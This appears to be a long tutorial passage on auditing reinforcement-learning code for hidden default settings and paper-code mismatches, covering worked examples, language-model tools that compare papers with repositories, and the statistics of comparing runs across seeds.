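Apparent conflicts between a paper and its code need checking, because many are false alarms. Abuelsamen recorded 39 apparent disagreements, of which only eight were real mismatches. Of the rest, 14 came from limits in the survey's own reading of the code, eight concerned unreleased components, five were the version differences described above, and four were contradictions within a paper.

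One false alarm involved a millionfold difference. The paper on OmniH2O, a method for controlling humanoid robots, gives the stumbling penalty a weight of −0.00125, while the code has −1,250. Four related weights matched exactly once Abuelsamen allowed for a constant factor of 1.25, so the paper's −0.00125 is probably a typo.

Even a real mismatch between a paper and its code doesn't show which value produced the results. Visual Dexterity, a paper on turning objects in a robot hand, reports training in 32,000 parallel simulations, but its released configuration sets 8,000 and the parent file sets 16,384. Abuelsamen wrote to every listed paper's authors. One reply led to the removal of a comparison. Another came from the first author of the robotic piano-playing paper PianoMime, who said that the released code had produced the results and that the paper's description of the reward "might be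 imprecise". The question of which value produced the results remained open for the other seven.

### Step 4: Read the history of each default

For every value that the paper doesn't state, the auditor should find out when and why it entered the code. Git can show which commit last changed a line, with its date and message. If a default changed after the experiments finished, the auditor should check the earlier value.

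The commit history can also contain better settings than the released ones. Wang and colleagues had AI agents reproduce a model called HELIX. One agent corrected the architecture to match the paper but kept the released batch size of 32 and learning rate of 0.000629. Its errors on two tests were 0.153 and 0.505, too high to count as a successful reproduction. Another commit had the paper's architecture, a batch size of 8 and a learning rate of 0.000575. An agent that used those settings got errors of 0.130 and 0.412, both within the accepted range.

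Library defaults can also change between versions. *Unboxing Default Argument Breaking Changes in 1 + 2 Data Science Libraries* (2024) counted 93 changes to default arguments in scikit-learn, NumPy and pandas. These changes affected 35% of the programs that use scikit-learn but only 0.13% of those that use NumPy, so a few changelogs are worth most of the auditor's time. The project's own tests may miss such changes, because tests reveal a change in a library's behaviour only if they run the part that changed (*Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems*).

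### Step 5: Trace each setting to the lines it should control

Searching the code for a parameter's name shows where the program reads it. If no line reads it, the parameter has no effect. For example, the Visual Dexterity configuration contains a distance-reward weight of −10 that the reward function never uses.

Sometimes the program reads a value and then cancels its effect. PhysHOI trains simulated humanoids to handle objects, and its paper gives nonzero weights to errors in an object's rotation. In the released reward function, the calculation of those errors is commented out and they are set to zero, so the weights have no effect. The method's success measure counts only the object's position, so its scores wouldn't reveal the problem.

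An option can also take effect in two places while its flag controls only one of them, so turning the flag off leaves the other active. The auditor therefore needs to find every line that implements the option, including lines that don't mention the flag.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical repository, a PPO agent learns to steer a delivery robot around a hospital. It earns 20 points for each delivery and loses points for collisions. The auditor pins the commit, stops the program after its first few updates, and checks six values against the paper.

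| Parameter | In the paper | Used by the program | Source of the value | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | Algorithm file | Stated, matching |
| Batch size | 64 | 256 | Launch script, which overrides the algorithm file | Stated, conflicting |
| Collision penalty | 5 | 1 | Fixed number in the reward function | Stated, conflicting |
| Reward rescaling | Off | Division off, clipping at ±10 on | Flag that governs only the division | Stated, conflicting |
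| Episode limit | – | 500 steps | Environment registration | Not stated |
| Gradient clipping | – | 0.5 | Library default | Not stated |

The learning rate needs no more work. For the batch size, the auditor has to find the command that produced the published runs, since the authors may not have used this launch script.

The collision penalty would have passed a quick check, because the configuration file gives 5, as the paper does. Only tracing the value through the code shows that no line reads it. Reward clipping also cut the reward for a delivery from 20 points to 10. With the penalty of 1 used in training, one delivery was worth ten collisions, compared with four according to the paper, so the agent had less incentive to avoid collisions.

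The episode limit is the most likely hidden default. The Git history shows that a colleague lowered it from 1,000 to 500 shortly before the published runs, with the message "shorter episodes for quick tests". If the training code treats the cut-off as a true ending, halving the limit makes the agent's value estimates worse. For an agent that earns 1 point per step at γ = 0.99, the estimate falls from 91 to about 83. The gradient-clipping default needs only a line in the appendix, because the library's changelog shows no change to it and the threshold had little effect in earlier tests. Measuring how much the batch size and the episode limit change the score requires training runs, which the next section covers.

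### Five defects in a charging benchmark

The car-charging benchmark simulates electric cars looking for charging stations on the road networks of Rabat and Tangier. It compares five ways of assigning cars to stations: random choice, a hand-written rule, a simple table-based learner, DQN and its variant Double DQN. Its developers audited the code by reading it and found five defects, none of which stopped the program.

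The simulator and the agents shared one random number generator. The simulator used it to decide when stations break down, and the agents used it to explore and to sample past experience. DQN takes up to 64 numbers per learning step and the random agent takes one, so the two faced different breakdowns even with the same seed. The statistical analysis paired runs by seed, assuming that paired runs faced the same conditions. In 42 pairs of runs, the number of cars always matched, but the record of breakdowns never did.

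In one codebase, a flag switched between an old and a new version of the reward. The new version limited each reward to between −2 and 1, but the code for this limit sat outside the condition that checked the flag, so it ran at either setting. Runs labelled as using the old reward therefore used the old reward with the new limit. The developers didn't measure the effect on results.

**Double normalisation.** One term of the reward divides the length of a detour in metres by 10,000. For the two neural-network agents, the code had already divided that length by 6,500 metres in Rabat or 2,000 in Tangier. For a 3,250-metre detour in Rabat, the intended value is 3,250 / 10,000 = 0.325, but the program computed 0.5 / 10,000 = 0.00005. The term could never exceed 0.0001, although its intended weight was 1 and the other terms had weights of 1.5 to 5. The table-based learner received the distance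 in metres and kept the full term, so the benchmark compared agents trained on different rewards. The fault affected only the reward given when a car finished charging.

When a car couldn't get a station, the program tried again every simulated second, and each failure added a rejection to the count and a penalty to the agent's stored experience. In one DQN configuration, the program recorded an average of 9,402 rejections per episode for 75 cars, inflating the count at least 125 times. That figure comes from one seed, but the counting error is deterministic, so more seeds wouldn't have made the error more certain. The size of the error varies with the scenario. Across the four non-random agents, the average inflation was 94 to 103 times in Rabat and 9 to 13 times in Tangier.

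The documentation described 17 inputs to the neural network, including four about the stations' power. The configuration defined those four and the program imported them, but no line added them to the network's input, so the network received only 13. The developers trained the network with 13 inputs and with 17, then tested both versions on 499 recorded situations. The two versions chose different actions 16.6% of the time with DQN and 16.3% with Double DQN, but no difference in charging results was statistically significant.

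### When a defect counts as confirmed

The developers counted a defect as confirmed only when they had four things:

1. A statement of what should always be true.
2. The exact path through the code that broke it.
3. The smallest set of conditions that reproduced the failure.
4. A fix with a regression test, an automatic test that fails if the old behaviour returns.

This rule would have removed most of Abuelsamen's false alarms, because a typo in a paper has no faulty code path. An outside auditor can usually do the first three but may need the authors' cooperation for the fourth.

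A confirmed defect may not change a study's conclusion. The developers had earlier compared two versions of DQN's reward, and a reanalysis found no significant difference in how long cars queued. The shared generator had affected those runs, so the developers repeated the comparison in 56 new runs, half with the shared generator and half with separate generators. The sequence of breakdowns differed in all 28 matched pairs, but the study's conclusion stayed the same.

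The test was too weak to offer much reassurance. With seven seeds, the smallest possible p-value is 2/2⁷, or about 0.016. Correcting for eight comparisons required a p-value below 0.05/8, or about 0.006, so even a very large effect could not have passed. The uncorrected p-values are more informative. The smallest was 0.22, which gives no sign of a large effect, but the test could have missed a modest one.

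### The eight-item checklist

The developers turned their findings into eight checks, each of which takes well under a day.

| Check | The code passes if |
|---|---|
| 1. Separate random generators | Two agents with the same seed face identical environment events |
| 2. Complete flags | Every line that belongs to an optional change depends on the same flag |
| 3. Consistent units | A known raw input gives a reward term within its declared range |
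| 4. Events counted once | A car that is rejected over many steps adds one to the counter |
| 5. Documented inputs | The documented, constructed and network input sizes are equal |
| 6. Same objective for every agent | One fixed step gives every agent the same active reward terms |
| 7. A clean "off" condition | Switching a change off reproduces a known earlier baseline |
| 8. Tested fixes | Each fix passes its own small test before the next full experiment |

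After any failure, the developers make the smallest possible fix, test it and start again from the first check, because a fix can break something that already passed. Check 6 is the least precise because it has no threshold for how similar in size the terms must be. A detour term shrunk to 0.0001 might still count as active, so check 3 would have to catch it.

The developers later found two new defects by using the checklist while regenerating the benchmark. In one, the code listed the available actions in the wrong format. This crashed the program as soon as a station filled up, so someone would have noticed it anyway. In the other, cars that had finished charging never left their stations, so the stations stayed full for 585 episodes in a row. This defect is better evidence for the checklist, because the simulation kept running and the developers found the fault only by measuring the simulator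 directly.

The checklist missed three other defects. In the first, a run meant to cover one traffic period covered all three because its worker processes reloaded the full configuration. Printing the effective configuration in every worker, as in step 2, would have exposed this, and the developers propose adding a similar check. The second defect produced results files without column headings, and the third corrupted the output captured during tests. The developers have used the checklist only on their own code, so how well it works elsewhere is unknown.

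### Comparing papers with code automatically

Reading a repository line by line is slow, and language models can do part of the work. The models that Baumgärtner and Gurevych tested on their SciCoQA benchmark missed more than half of the real mismatches, but most of what the strong ones reported was correct. The researchers checked 224 reports on 20 papers that matched no known mismatch. They judged 94.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reports valid, 85.7% of GPT-5's and 67.0% of those from GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller open model. Each of these models found only 41% to 56% of the known mismatches and valid new ones combined.

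These rates are weak evidence of how well models find hidden defaults, because SciCoQA doesn't count a mismatched default that users can change. The researchers also dropped most reports of conflicting settings from the combined list because they considered them minor. So a model that spotted a wrong default learning rate would usually have received no credit.

*Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) searches in both directions to try to find more mismatches. Some agents take claims from the paper and look for them in the code, while others pick out notable code and look for it in the paper. The second search can find details that the paper omits. The table gives the results with GPT-5.4 on SciCoQA's 92 real mismatches, converted from percentages to counts.

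| Method | Mismatches found | False reports |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 54 (58.7%) | 5 |
| Several agents searching both ways | 69 (75.0%) | 24 |
| Dude | 74 (80.4%) | 5 |

The false-report column excludes valid reports that weren't on SciCoQA's list. On 20 recent conference papers, Dude produced 45 valid reports and a single model produced 29; each also produced three invalid ones. Nobody knows how many mismatches those papers contain, so these figures don't give a detection rate.

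Dude keeps false reports low by discarding code that seems unimportant to the paper. Liu and colleagues give the example of code that stores a model's numbers in 8 bits, which matters in a paper about compressing models but not in one about a new architecture. Without this filter, Dude found one more real mismatch and made 26 false reports. But the filter might also discard ordinary-looking defaults. SciCoQA excludes most mismatches involving such defaults, so the test can't show how many the filter would miss.

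As a side study to ReproBridge, Wang and colleagues had AI agents compare 36 papers with their code. The agents recorded 238 contradictions involving 669 tasks, where a task is one published number to reproduce. Of these contradictions, 41 concerned hyperparameters, spread over 26 papers. For example, *Manifold-Aware Perturbations* gives a learning rate of 0.0001, but its training scripts and 171 saved run files have 0.001.

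The saved files suggest that the authors used 0.001. But ReproBridge follows the paper whenever it conflicts with the code, so it may have chosen the wrong value here. In 19 cases, an agent reproduced a result from this paper using the original code, then failed with ReproBridge's repaired version. Wang and colleagues don't trace those failures to the learning rate, but choosing the wrong value could cause them. In the PianoMime case, too, the error was in the paper rather than the code.

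No one has checked the 238 contradictions by hand, so it is unknown how many are false alarms or how many others were missed. Their effect on the scores is also unknown. Wang and colleagues measured the accuracy of a separate tool, which checks whether a reported result came from a genuine run. Human reviewers found 39 invalid results among 818. The tool caught 31 of them with Codex and 24 with Claude, and each version wrongly flagged four of the 779 valid results.

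The comparison also started from what each paper states. The agents recorded only 11 cases in which the paper did not give the setting, surely a small fraction of the settings that 36 papers leave out.

Economists have used language models on a much larger scale. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) processed 4,452 replication packages, both reading the code and rerunning the calculations, and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices.

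SciCoQA, Dude and the ReproBridge comparison all work from the paper and the repository, so they can miss values set by an installed library or an unsaved launch command. Giving the model the printout from step 2 along with the paper would supply those values, but none of the three studies tested this.

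## Auditing a codebase by running it

Reading the delivery robot's repository shows that someone halved the episode limit, but only training runs can show how many deliveries were lost as a result. Running the code also exposes faults that are hard to find by reading. *ReproRepo* (2026) collects reproducibility problems reported on GitHub and tests whether an AI agent can find them without running the code. The agent did best on wrong set-ups, which made up more than half of the problems. It did worse on programs that finish but give a wrong number, because finding those errors often requires running the code.

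A full training run can take days, so an auditor should begin with tests that take minutes.

### Does the setting do anything?

The dead-parameter test needs three short runs, each just long enough for a few weight updates:

1. Run the program twice with the same seed and settings, and check that the final weights are identical.
2. Change one value, keep the seed and run the program again.
3. Compare the weights. If they are still identical, the setting had no effect on this run.

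Each additional setting requires one more run. If the first step fails, the seed doesn't control all of the randomness, and the later comparison is meaningless. Shmueli and Shperberg's code would probably fail the first step because its seed never reaches any of the random number generators.

For the delivery robot, the auditor could raise the collision penalty in the configuration file from 5 to 500. The weights would stay exactly the same, because the reward function uses a fixed penalty of 1 instead of the configured value.

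Changing a parameter can leave the final weights identical even when the code uses that parameter, if the run is too short or the change too small. An episode limit of 500 steps has no effect on a 300-step run, and raising the gradient-clipping threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 does nothing if no gradient exceeds 0.5. Slightly longer runs and more extreme values make both problems less likely.

If changing a setting changes the trained weights, the setting has some effect, but it may not be the intended one. Switching off the robot's reward-rescaling flag would change the weights, for example, but leave the clipping on. A setting that should be irrelevant to training, such as the number of test episodes, can also change the weights if testing and training share a random number generator.

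The auditor should also check that training updates the weights it is supposed to train. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes faults in which training starts normally but never updates them. The auditor can catch this by comparing each group of weights before and after one update.

Planting a known fault in code shows whether a test can catch faults, but only if the planted fault changes the code's behavior. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) tried 21 faulty versions of scoring code on three targets, and only 57 of the 63 combinations behaved differently from the original code.

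### Reproduce a known number first

Before changing any setting, the auditor should run the code as released and try to reproduce a published result. Otherwise, a later difference from that result could come from the auditor's hardware or library versions rather than the setting under test.

A faithful rerun can score outside the published 95% interval because both averages are noisy. If the two sets of runs have the same size and spread, this happens about 17% of the time. An interval for the difference between the two averages accounts for the noise in both.

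Code that reproduces its reported numbers can still contain hidden defaults. *Beyond the Text* (2026) audited 96 repositories written by AI research agents. Of these, 33 reproduced their reported numbers, but eight of the 33 contained code that contradicted the written claims. The warehouse team's repository would also reproduce its numbers, because a rerun would load the same forgotten file.

### Give two programs the same input

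Differential testing means giving two implementations the same input and treating any difference in output as something to explain. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of software testing, presents it as one way to judge a program when nobody knows the right answer in advance. The two implementations can be separate libraries or the same program run with two configurations.

The audit that takes the least compute requires no training. The auditor saves one batch of experience, loads the same starting weights into both programs, and compares the returns, the advantages, the loss and the updated weights in that order. The first quantity that differs shows which part of the code to inspect. For three rewards of 1, for example, a program with γ = 0.99 computes a return of 2.97 and one with γ = 0.95 computes 2.85. The comparison involves no noise, so a gap larger than rounding error means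 the programs compute that quantity differently.

The auditor can test two environments in a similar way, by replaying the same list of actions in both and comparing the observations, rewards and end-of-episode signals. The replay has to run past the shorter episode limit to reveal a difference between the limits.

These checks miss settings that act over a whole run, such as the exploration schedule, so the last stage is to train agents with both programs. Even two correct programs will produce different scores, so Hundal and colleagues treated the hyperparameters as the input and the set of scores from several runs as the output. The auditor then has to decide whether the two sets of scores differ.

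### Comparing two sets of scores

One measure is the probability of improvement, the chance that a random run of X beats a random run of Y. To estimate it, compare every run of X with every run of Y:

P(X > Y) = (pairs that X wins + half of the tied pairs) / all pairs

Suppose five runs of X score 10, 12, 14, 15 and 20, and five runs of Y score 9, 11, 13, 16 and 17. X's runs beat one, two, three, three and five of Y's runs, respectively. That makes 14 wins out of 25 pairs, or 0.56, where 0.5 would mean no advantage.

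This is very weak evidence that X is better. If X and Y were identical, a result at least this lopsided would occur about 84% of the time. With five runs each, a rank test gives p < 0.05 only if one side wins at least 23 of the 25 pairs.

The probability of improvement also does not depend on the size of each win. It would still be 0.56 if X's best run had scored 2,000 instead of 20. The auditor should therefore also report the difference in averages, which here is 14.2 − 13.2 = 1.

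A bootstrap interval shows how uncertain such an estimate is. Patterson and colleagues describe the procedure, which works like this for the difference in averages:

1. Draw five scores at random from X's five, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some repeat and others drop out.
2. Do the same for Y, and calculate the difference between the two new averages.
3. Repeat this about 10,000 times.
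4. Sort the results and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%. The range that remains is the 95% interval.

For these ten scores, the bootstrap interval runs from roughly −3 to 5. The standard t-interval, which assumes that scores follow a bell curve, is wider, at −4.2 to 6.2. The bootstrap interval is too narrow because resampling n values gives an estimated variance of their average that is only (n − 1)/n of the correct value, or 80% for five runs and 50% for two. In simulations in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026), 95% bootstrap intervals from two runs per method contained the true difference as little as 73% of the time. With five to eight runs, coverage was close to 95% in most cases.

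Neither kind of interval can account for a rare failure that never appeared in the runs. Patterson and colleagues trained DQN on Puddle World, a small navigation task, where about 5% of runs score very badly. A set of ten runs contains no such failure about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6). In their example of such a set, four types of confidence interval missed the true average. About 20 runs gave accurate bootstrap intervals, and 30 gave a good estimate of the average.

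Hundal and colleagues count X as better only if the interval for the probability of improvement excludes 0.5 and its upper end exceeds 0.75. The second condition is meant to rule out trivial advantages, but it is lenient, since an interval from 0.51 to 0.76 would pass. A noisier experiment also makes a high upper end more likely.

### Pairing the seeds

Some seeds are harder than others for every configuration, perhaps because the agent starts in a bad position. If the auditor runs both configurations on the same seeds, subtracting the scores seed by seed cancels much of this shared variation.

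If the ten scores above came from five shared seeds, in the order listed, the paired differences are 1, 1, 1, −1 and 3. The average difference is still 1, but the t-interval narrows from (−4.2, 6.2) to (−0.8, 2.8). The scores have to be paired by seed, because sorting two unrelated lists and pairing them in order would also narrow the interval, but spuriously.

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the variance of the average difference over n shared seeds:

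variance = (σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀) / n

Here σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of the two configurations, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their scores on the same seed. If the standard deviations are equal, pairing improves precision as much as multiplying the number of runs by 1/(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5 is equivalent to doubling the number of runs, and a correlation of 0.9 is equivalent to multiplying it by ten.

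Sharma measured correlations between 0.68 and 0.99 in a simulated economy where a government agent learned tax policy with and without the option of paying a basic income. Over 22 seeds, the basic income lowered wealth inequality by 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paired interval ran from −0.052 to −0.027. The unpaired interval ran from −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

Such high correlations may be unusual. Sharma added one option to an otherwise unchanged program, and the seed seems to have determined which broad tax policy the government settled on. Two separately written PPO libraries use their random numbers differently, so their results may be uncorrelated even with the same seed. *OSCC* (2026), a study of games with hidden information, found that pairing cut the variance to about 44% of its unpaired value, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. It also warns that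 a bootstrap must resample whole pairs, because resampling each side separately loses the benefit of pairing.

Pairing can reduce precision when the paired results are uncorrelated. With five seeds, a paired t-interval uses a multiplier of 2.78 instead of 2.31, which makes it about 20% wider. A negative correlation makes it wider still.

Correlation also depends on how the code uses its random generators. If the agent and the environment share a generator, the pairing can be lost, as it was in the charging benchmark. Patterson and colleagues point out that even an extra network layer is enough to cause this, because the larger network draws more random numbers for its starting weights. Giving the agent and the environment separate generators, each with its own seed, fixes the problem.

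### When a difference isn't significant

An interval that includes zero doesn't show that two configurations are equivalent. The unpaired interval of −4.2 to 6.2 is compatible with no difference, but also with X being 6 points better on a score of about 14. A finding of "no significant difference" from such a test is therefore almost no evidence about the default's effect.

To show equivalence, the auditor first chooses a margin δ, the largest difference too small to matter. The configurations count as equivalent if the whole 90% interval for their difference lies between −δ and δ. The level is 90% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests at 5%, one against −δ and one against δ.

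Knopov and Shvai applied an equivalence test to an earlier comparison of two ways of training an image model, with two runs each. The average scores were within 0.006 of each other, inside the 0.01 margin, but the test couldn't establish equivalence (p = 0.33). With so few runs, it had about a 3% chance of doing so even if the methods were identical. Raising that chance to 80% would have taken 12 runs per method.

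*Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) changed the hyperparameters of a neural network one at a time, trying 25 alternative values. The scores ranged from 0.254 to 0.315, against 0.276 for the baseline, and the paper concludes that no setting degrades performance. But the baseline's own score ranged from 0.224 to 0.362 across five seeds. Noise that large could easily hide a real loss of 0.02, so the sweep rules out only large effects.

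### How many runs

The number of runs depends on the size of the effect compared with the standard deviation σ between seeds. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% threshold, each configuration needs about

n = 15.7 × (σ/Δ)²

runs on independent seeds. With paired seeds, multiply n by 1 − ρ. Showing equivalence within a margin δ takes slightly more, about 17.1 × (σ/δ)², even if the true difference is zero.

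| Difference or margin | Runs per configuration, independent seeds | Paired seeds, ρ = 0.5 | To show equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 16 | 8 | 18 |
| Half | 63 | 32 | 69 |
| A quarter | 252 | 126 | 275 |

These formulas use a normal approximation and slightly underestimate the number of runs needed when samples are small. Knopov and Shvai advise using at least five runs whenever their equivalence formula gives fewer.

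Small effects take many runs to detect. Finding the 85-point shift from Gou and Lu's corrupted value, against a standard deviation of 146 between seeds, takes about 47 runs per configuration. Five runs, a common number in published work, give an 80% chance of detection only if the true difference is about two standard deviations.

The auditor also needs to know σ, which a small pilot estimates poorly. Knopov and Shvai estimated from two runs per method that 12 runs were needed, but the 95% interval ran from 4 to 3,542. They suggest planning with a cautious upper estimate of the variance instead of the pilot's variance.

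Another way to save compute is to add runs gradually. Adding runs until p drops below 0.05 produces too many false positives, because each test is another chance of one. *AdaStop* (2023) introduces a test that corrects for this and stops once it can tell the algorithms apart. It saves the most compute when the difference between them is large.

### Finding the setting responsible

Suppose the delivery robot makes fewer deliveries with the program's settings than with the paper's. Four settings differ: the batch size, the collision penalty, the reward clipping and the episode limit. There are three ways to find which one causes the drop.

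- **One at a time.** Start from the paper's settings and switch one setting to the program's value in each test. With k differing settings, this takes k + 1 configurations, including the starting point.
- **By halves.** Switch half of the settings together. If the score drops, the cause is in that half, and if it doesn't, the cause is in the other. Then split the guilty half again. Each round halves the number of suspects.
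- **Every combination.** With two values per setting, this takes 2ᵏ configurations.

| Differing settings | One at a time | By halves, including both starting configurations | Every combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 16 |
| 8 | 9 | 5 | 256 |
| 16 | 17 | 6 | 65,536 |

Each round of halving relies on the earlier choices being correct. If noise leads to the wrong choice in 10% of rounds, a search through 16 settings gets all four rounds right only 66% of the time. Halving also assumes that a single setting is responsible.

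Both of the less demanding methods can fail when settings interact. In the earlier example, an agent earns 1 point per step at γ = 0.99, and its correct value estimate is 100. One program has a long episode limit and adds the estimated future value at the cut-off. Another has a short limit and treats the cut-off as a true ending.

| Episode limit | At the cut-off | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|
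| 27,000 steps | Adds future value | 100 |
| 50 steps | Adds future value | 100 |
| 27,000 steps | Treats it as an ending | 99.6 |
| 50 steps | Treats it as an ending | 34 |

Changing either setting alone from the first row barely affects the estimate, so a one-at-a-time test would miss both. Halving also fails if the two settings fall into different halves, because neither half reproduces the problem. The remedy that takes the fewest runs is to repeat the one-at-a-time test from the last row. Restoring either setting there fixes the estimate, which shows that the problem requires both changes. The second test roughly doubles the number of configurations, to 2k + 2.

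Interactions may be uncommon among ordinary numerical settings. *hpo in rl*, a project page on tuning DQN, PPO and SAC, reports that almost all hyperparameters matter but that their interactions were "fairly benign". Interactions are a bigger concern for on-off switches in the code. For example, the effect of value clipping depends on reward scaling.

When k is small, testing every combination can also take fewer runs than testing one setting at a time. To detect an effect of one standard deviation, the one-at-a-time test on the delivery robot needs 16 runs for each of five configurations, or 80 in total. Running all 16 combinations twice takes only 32. Half of those runs use each setting's old value and half use its new one, so every setting still gets a comparison of 16 runs against 16. This comparison measures the setting's average effect across all values of the others, and two runs per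 combination are too few to estimate a particular interaction precisely.

Whichever method the auditor uses, every configuration needs the same final test, such as counting the robot's deliveries and collisions over a fixed number of steps. Training rewards aren't comparable, because two of the four settings change how the program calculates them. The final test also needs a single episode limit. On Mountain Car, where a car must climb a steep hill, Patterson and colleagues found that a limit of 200 steps made an algorithm look better and more consistent than a limit of 10,000, because the shorter limit cut off the worst episodes.

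Testing many settings also produces false alarms. With 25 harmless settings and a 5% threshold, the chance of at least one "significant" result is about 72%. Patterson and colleagues recommend dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.002 here and requires more runs. The largest drop in performance among many noisy results is also likely to be partly luck, so the auditor should retest that setting on new seeds before concluding that it caused the drop.

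## Which published claims a hidden default undermines

An audit can show that a hidden default changed a score. Whether the paper's conclusion falls with the score depends on what the authors concluded from it. Most papers that introduce a method rely on the same short argument:

1. Method A scored higher than method B.
2. Both methods ran under the same settings, s.
3. The settings s are fair to both methods.
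4. So A is better than B.

A hidden default can break this argument in several places. "Method A scored higher" assumes that both methods were tested the same way, but OpenAI's PPO probably got its huge Atlantis score because its games could run longer than other teams allowed. "Both ran under the same settings" can be false even within one package, as when OpenAI released PPO with code-level optimisations that its TRPO lacked. Papers usually don't state the assumption that s is fair to both methods, and authors can't defend a value they don't know they used. The warehouse team, who think they ran a discount factor of 0.99, would have to argue that 0.95 suits PPO as well as it suits their own method.

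Even if every premise holds, the experiment shows only that A scored higher than B under s. It supports the conclusion that A is better only if s makes no difference or is the setting readers will use. Readers can't check either condition when s is a hidden default.

### Scores, rankings and explanations

A published score is the easiest claim to undermine, because any consequential default changes it. Other claims may still hold. For example, C51's average fell sharply once its developers corrected the Atlantis score, but C51 still beat its baselines. Rankings are more robust than scores because a default that helps or hurts two methods equally doesn't change their order.

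Hidden defaults most easily undermine claims about why a method won. Researchers usually credit their new idea, and that can be wrong even when the ranking is right. Someone who chose OpenAI's PPO over its TRPO in 2018 probably got the better program. But Engstrom and colleagues found that PPO without clipping, tuned separately, did about as well on two of three tasks, so clipping, PPO's new idea, was probably not the main reason.

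Castro traces such problems to a gap between the mathematics and the code. Papers describe a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a distribution of starting states, a reward function and rules for moving between states. On Atari, library options alter all five. Frame skip, the reduced action set, reward clipping and the life-loss rule change four of them. Frame stacking also alters the states by showing the agent its last few screens, usually four, at once. Most implementations alter the starting states by opening each game with a random number of idle steps, up to 30.

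An explanation that refers only to the formal task may describe a different game from the one the agent played. Castro recommends that authors state how the formalism maps to the code and report the training discount factor separately from the evaluation discount factor, which is normally 1 on Atari.

### When a ranking survives

Let μ_A(s) be method A's expected score under settings s. The gap between the methods is

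Δ(s) = μ_A(s) − μ_B(s)

The ranking survives if Δ(s) has the same sign for every plausible value of s. Suppose the warehouse team finally tests three discount factors, with these invented results:

| γ | Their method | PPO | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, the hidden default | 60 | 40 | +20 |
| 0.99, as published | 90 | 85 | +5 |
| 0.995 | 88 | 93 | −5 |

Correcting the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.99 changes both scores a great deal, but the team's method still beats PPO. It loses its lead only at 0.995, a value many researchers would consider for a task with delayed rewards. The team can claim to have beaten PPO at 0.95 and 0.99, but not in general.

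The restriction to plausible values of s matters because no ranking would survive every possible value. The sensible limit is the one in the definition of a hidden default, which counts only reasonable alternatives.

Testing the condition also takes many runs. Detecting a gap of half a standard deviation takes 63 runs per method at each value, so comparing two methods at three values takes 378 runs. Few teams can do this for every parameter, so it makes most sense for the defaults that an audit has flagged.

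The list of tasks is also part of s. Castro shows that the ranking of DQN and Rainbow can change with the choice of Atari games. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* measured the same effect for algorithms that learn only from recorded data, using 2,000 random subsets of 12 from its 57 robotics and navigation datasets. In 23.8% of the subsets, the winner differed from the winner on the full set.

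### Do shared defaults make a comparison fair?

Using the same default for every method stops designers from spending months tuning their own method while the baseline runs untuned. It also suits the narrow question of how well each method works without tuning. People often make the stronger claim that a default can't bias a comparison if every method uses it.

But a shared default cancels out only if it changes both methods' scores by the same amount. In the invented table, a γ of 0.95 lowers the new method's score by 30 points from its best, and PPO's by 53. Real defaults can be just as uneven. Rao and colleagues found that normalising observations helped TRPO and hurt TD3.

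Adkins, Bowling and White measured how much a method depends on tuning in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They put the scores from every task on a common scale and define

sensitivity = P − C

P is a method's average score with the best setting for each task, and C is its average score with the best single setting for all tasks. Suppose one setting scores 1.0 on HalfCheetah and 0.2 on Swimmer, while another scores 0.7 and 0.8. Then P is (1.0 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9, C is (0.7 + 0.8)/2 = 0.75, and the sensitivity, P − C, is 0.15.

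Adkins and colleagues tested plain PPO and six versions with different kinds of normalisation on five simulated robots. They tried 625 combinations of four hyperparameters with 200 runs each, more than 4.3 million runs in total. No normalised version both raised the tuned score P and lowered sensitivity, although researchers often credit normalisation with making an algorithm easier to tune.

All three kinds of advantage normalisation raised both sensitivity and P, the score when settings are tuned for each robot. In the two that divide the advantages by the spread of recent returns, sensitivity rose by more than P. The score for the best shared setting, C, equals P minus the sensitivity, so these two versions beat plain PPO when researchers tune for each robot but lose to it when all the robots share one setting. A paper that reports the win without saying that the settings were tuned for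 each robot leaves out the condition that produced it. The five robots are fairly similar, so the pattern may differ on other tasks.

### Where the defaults came from

Critics object that shared defaults were usually tuned for one method, which puts every other method at a disadvantage. The best test of this objection only partly supports it. In *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024) ran about 108,000 experiments with two relatives of DQN on 26 Atari games. They ranked each hyperparameter's candidate values from best to worst and checked whether the order changed in a new situation.

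The ranking of hyperparameter values mostly held between the two agents. It mostly changed when training went from 400,000 frames to 40 million, and it changed most from game to game. For batch size, the best values on Kangaroo were among the worst on Gopher. A default tuned for a similar algorithm may therefore do less harm than one tuned for another task or a different length of training. Because both agents learn in much the same way, the result is only weak evidence about using DQN's settings for PPO.

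The small constant in Adam's denominator was among the settings that most needed retuning for longer training, although Andrychowicz and colleagues had found that it made no difference to PPO on simulated robots. An auditor therefore can't rule out a default just because it was harmless elsewhere.

The comparison between Rainbow and SimPLe shows how training length can decide a ranking. The SimPLe paper reported that its method, which was meant to learn from little data, beat Rainbow when agents had only 100,000 actions to learn from. Rainbow's published settings came from runs of 50 million actions, 500 times as many. Other researchers then retuned Rainbow for the short runs and called the result Data Efficient Rainbow. It trained after every action instead of every fourth one, which allowed up to 100,000 updates instead of 25,000, and its learning targets used the rewards of ten steps instead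 of three. With these and other changes, Rainbow beat SimPLe.

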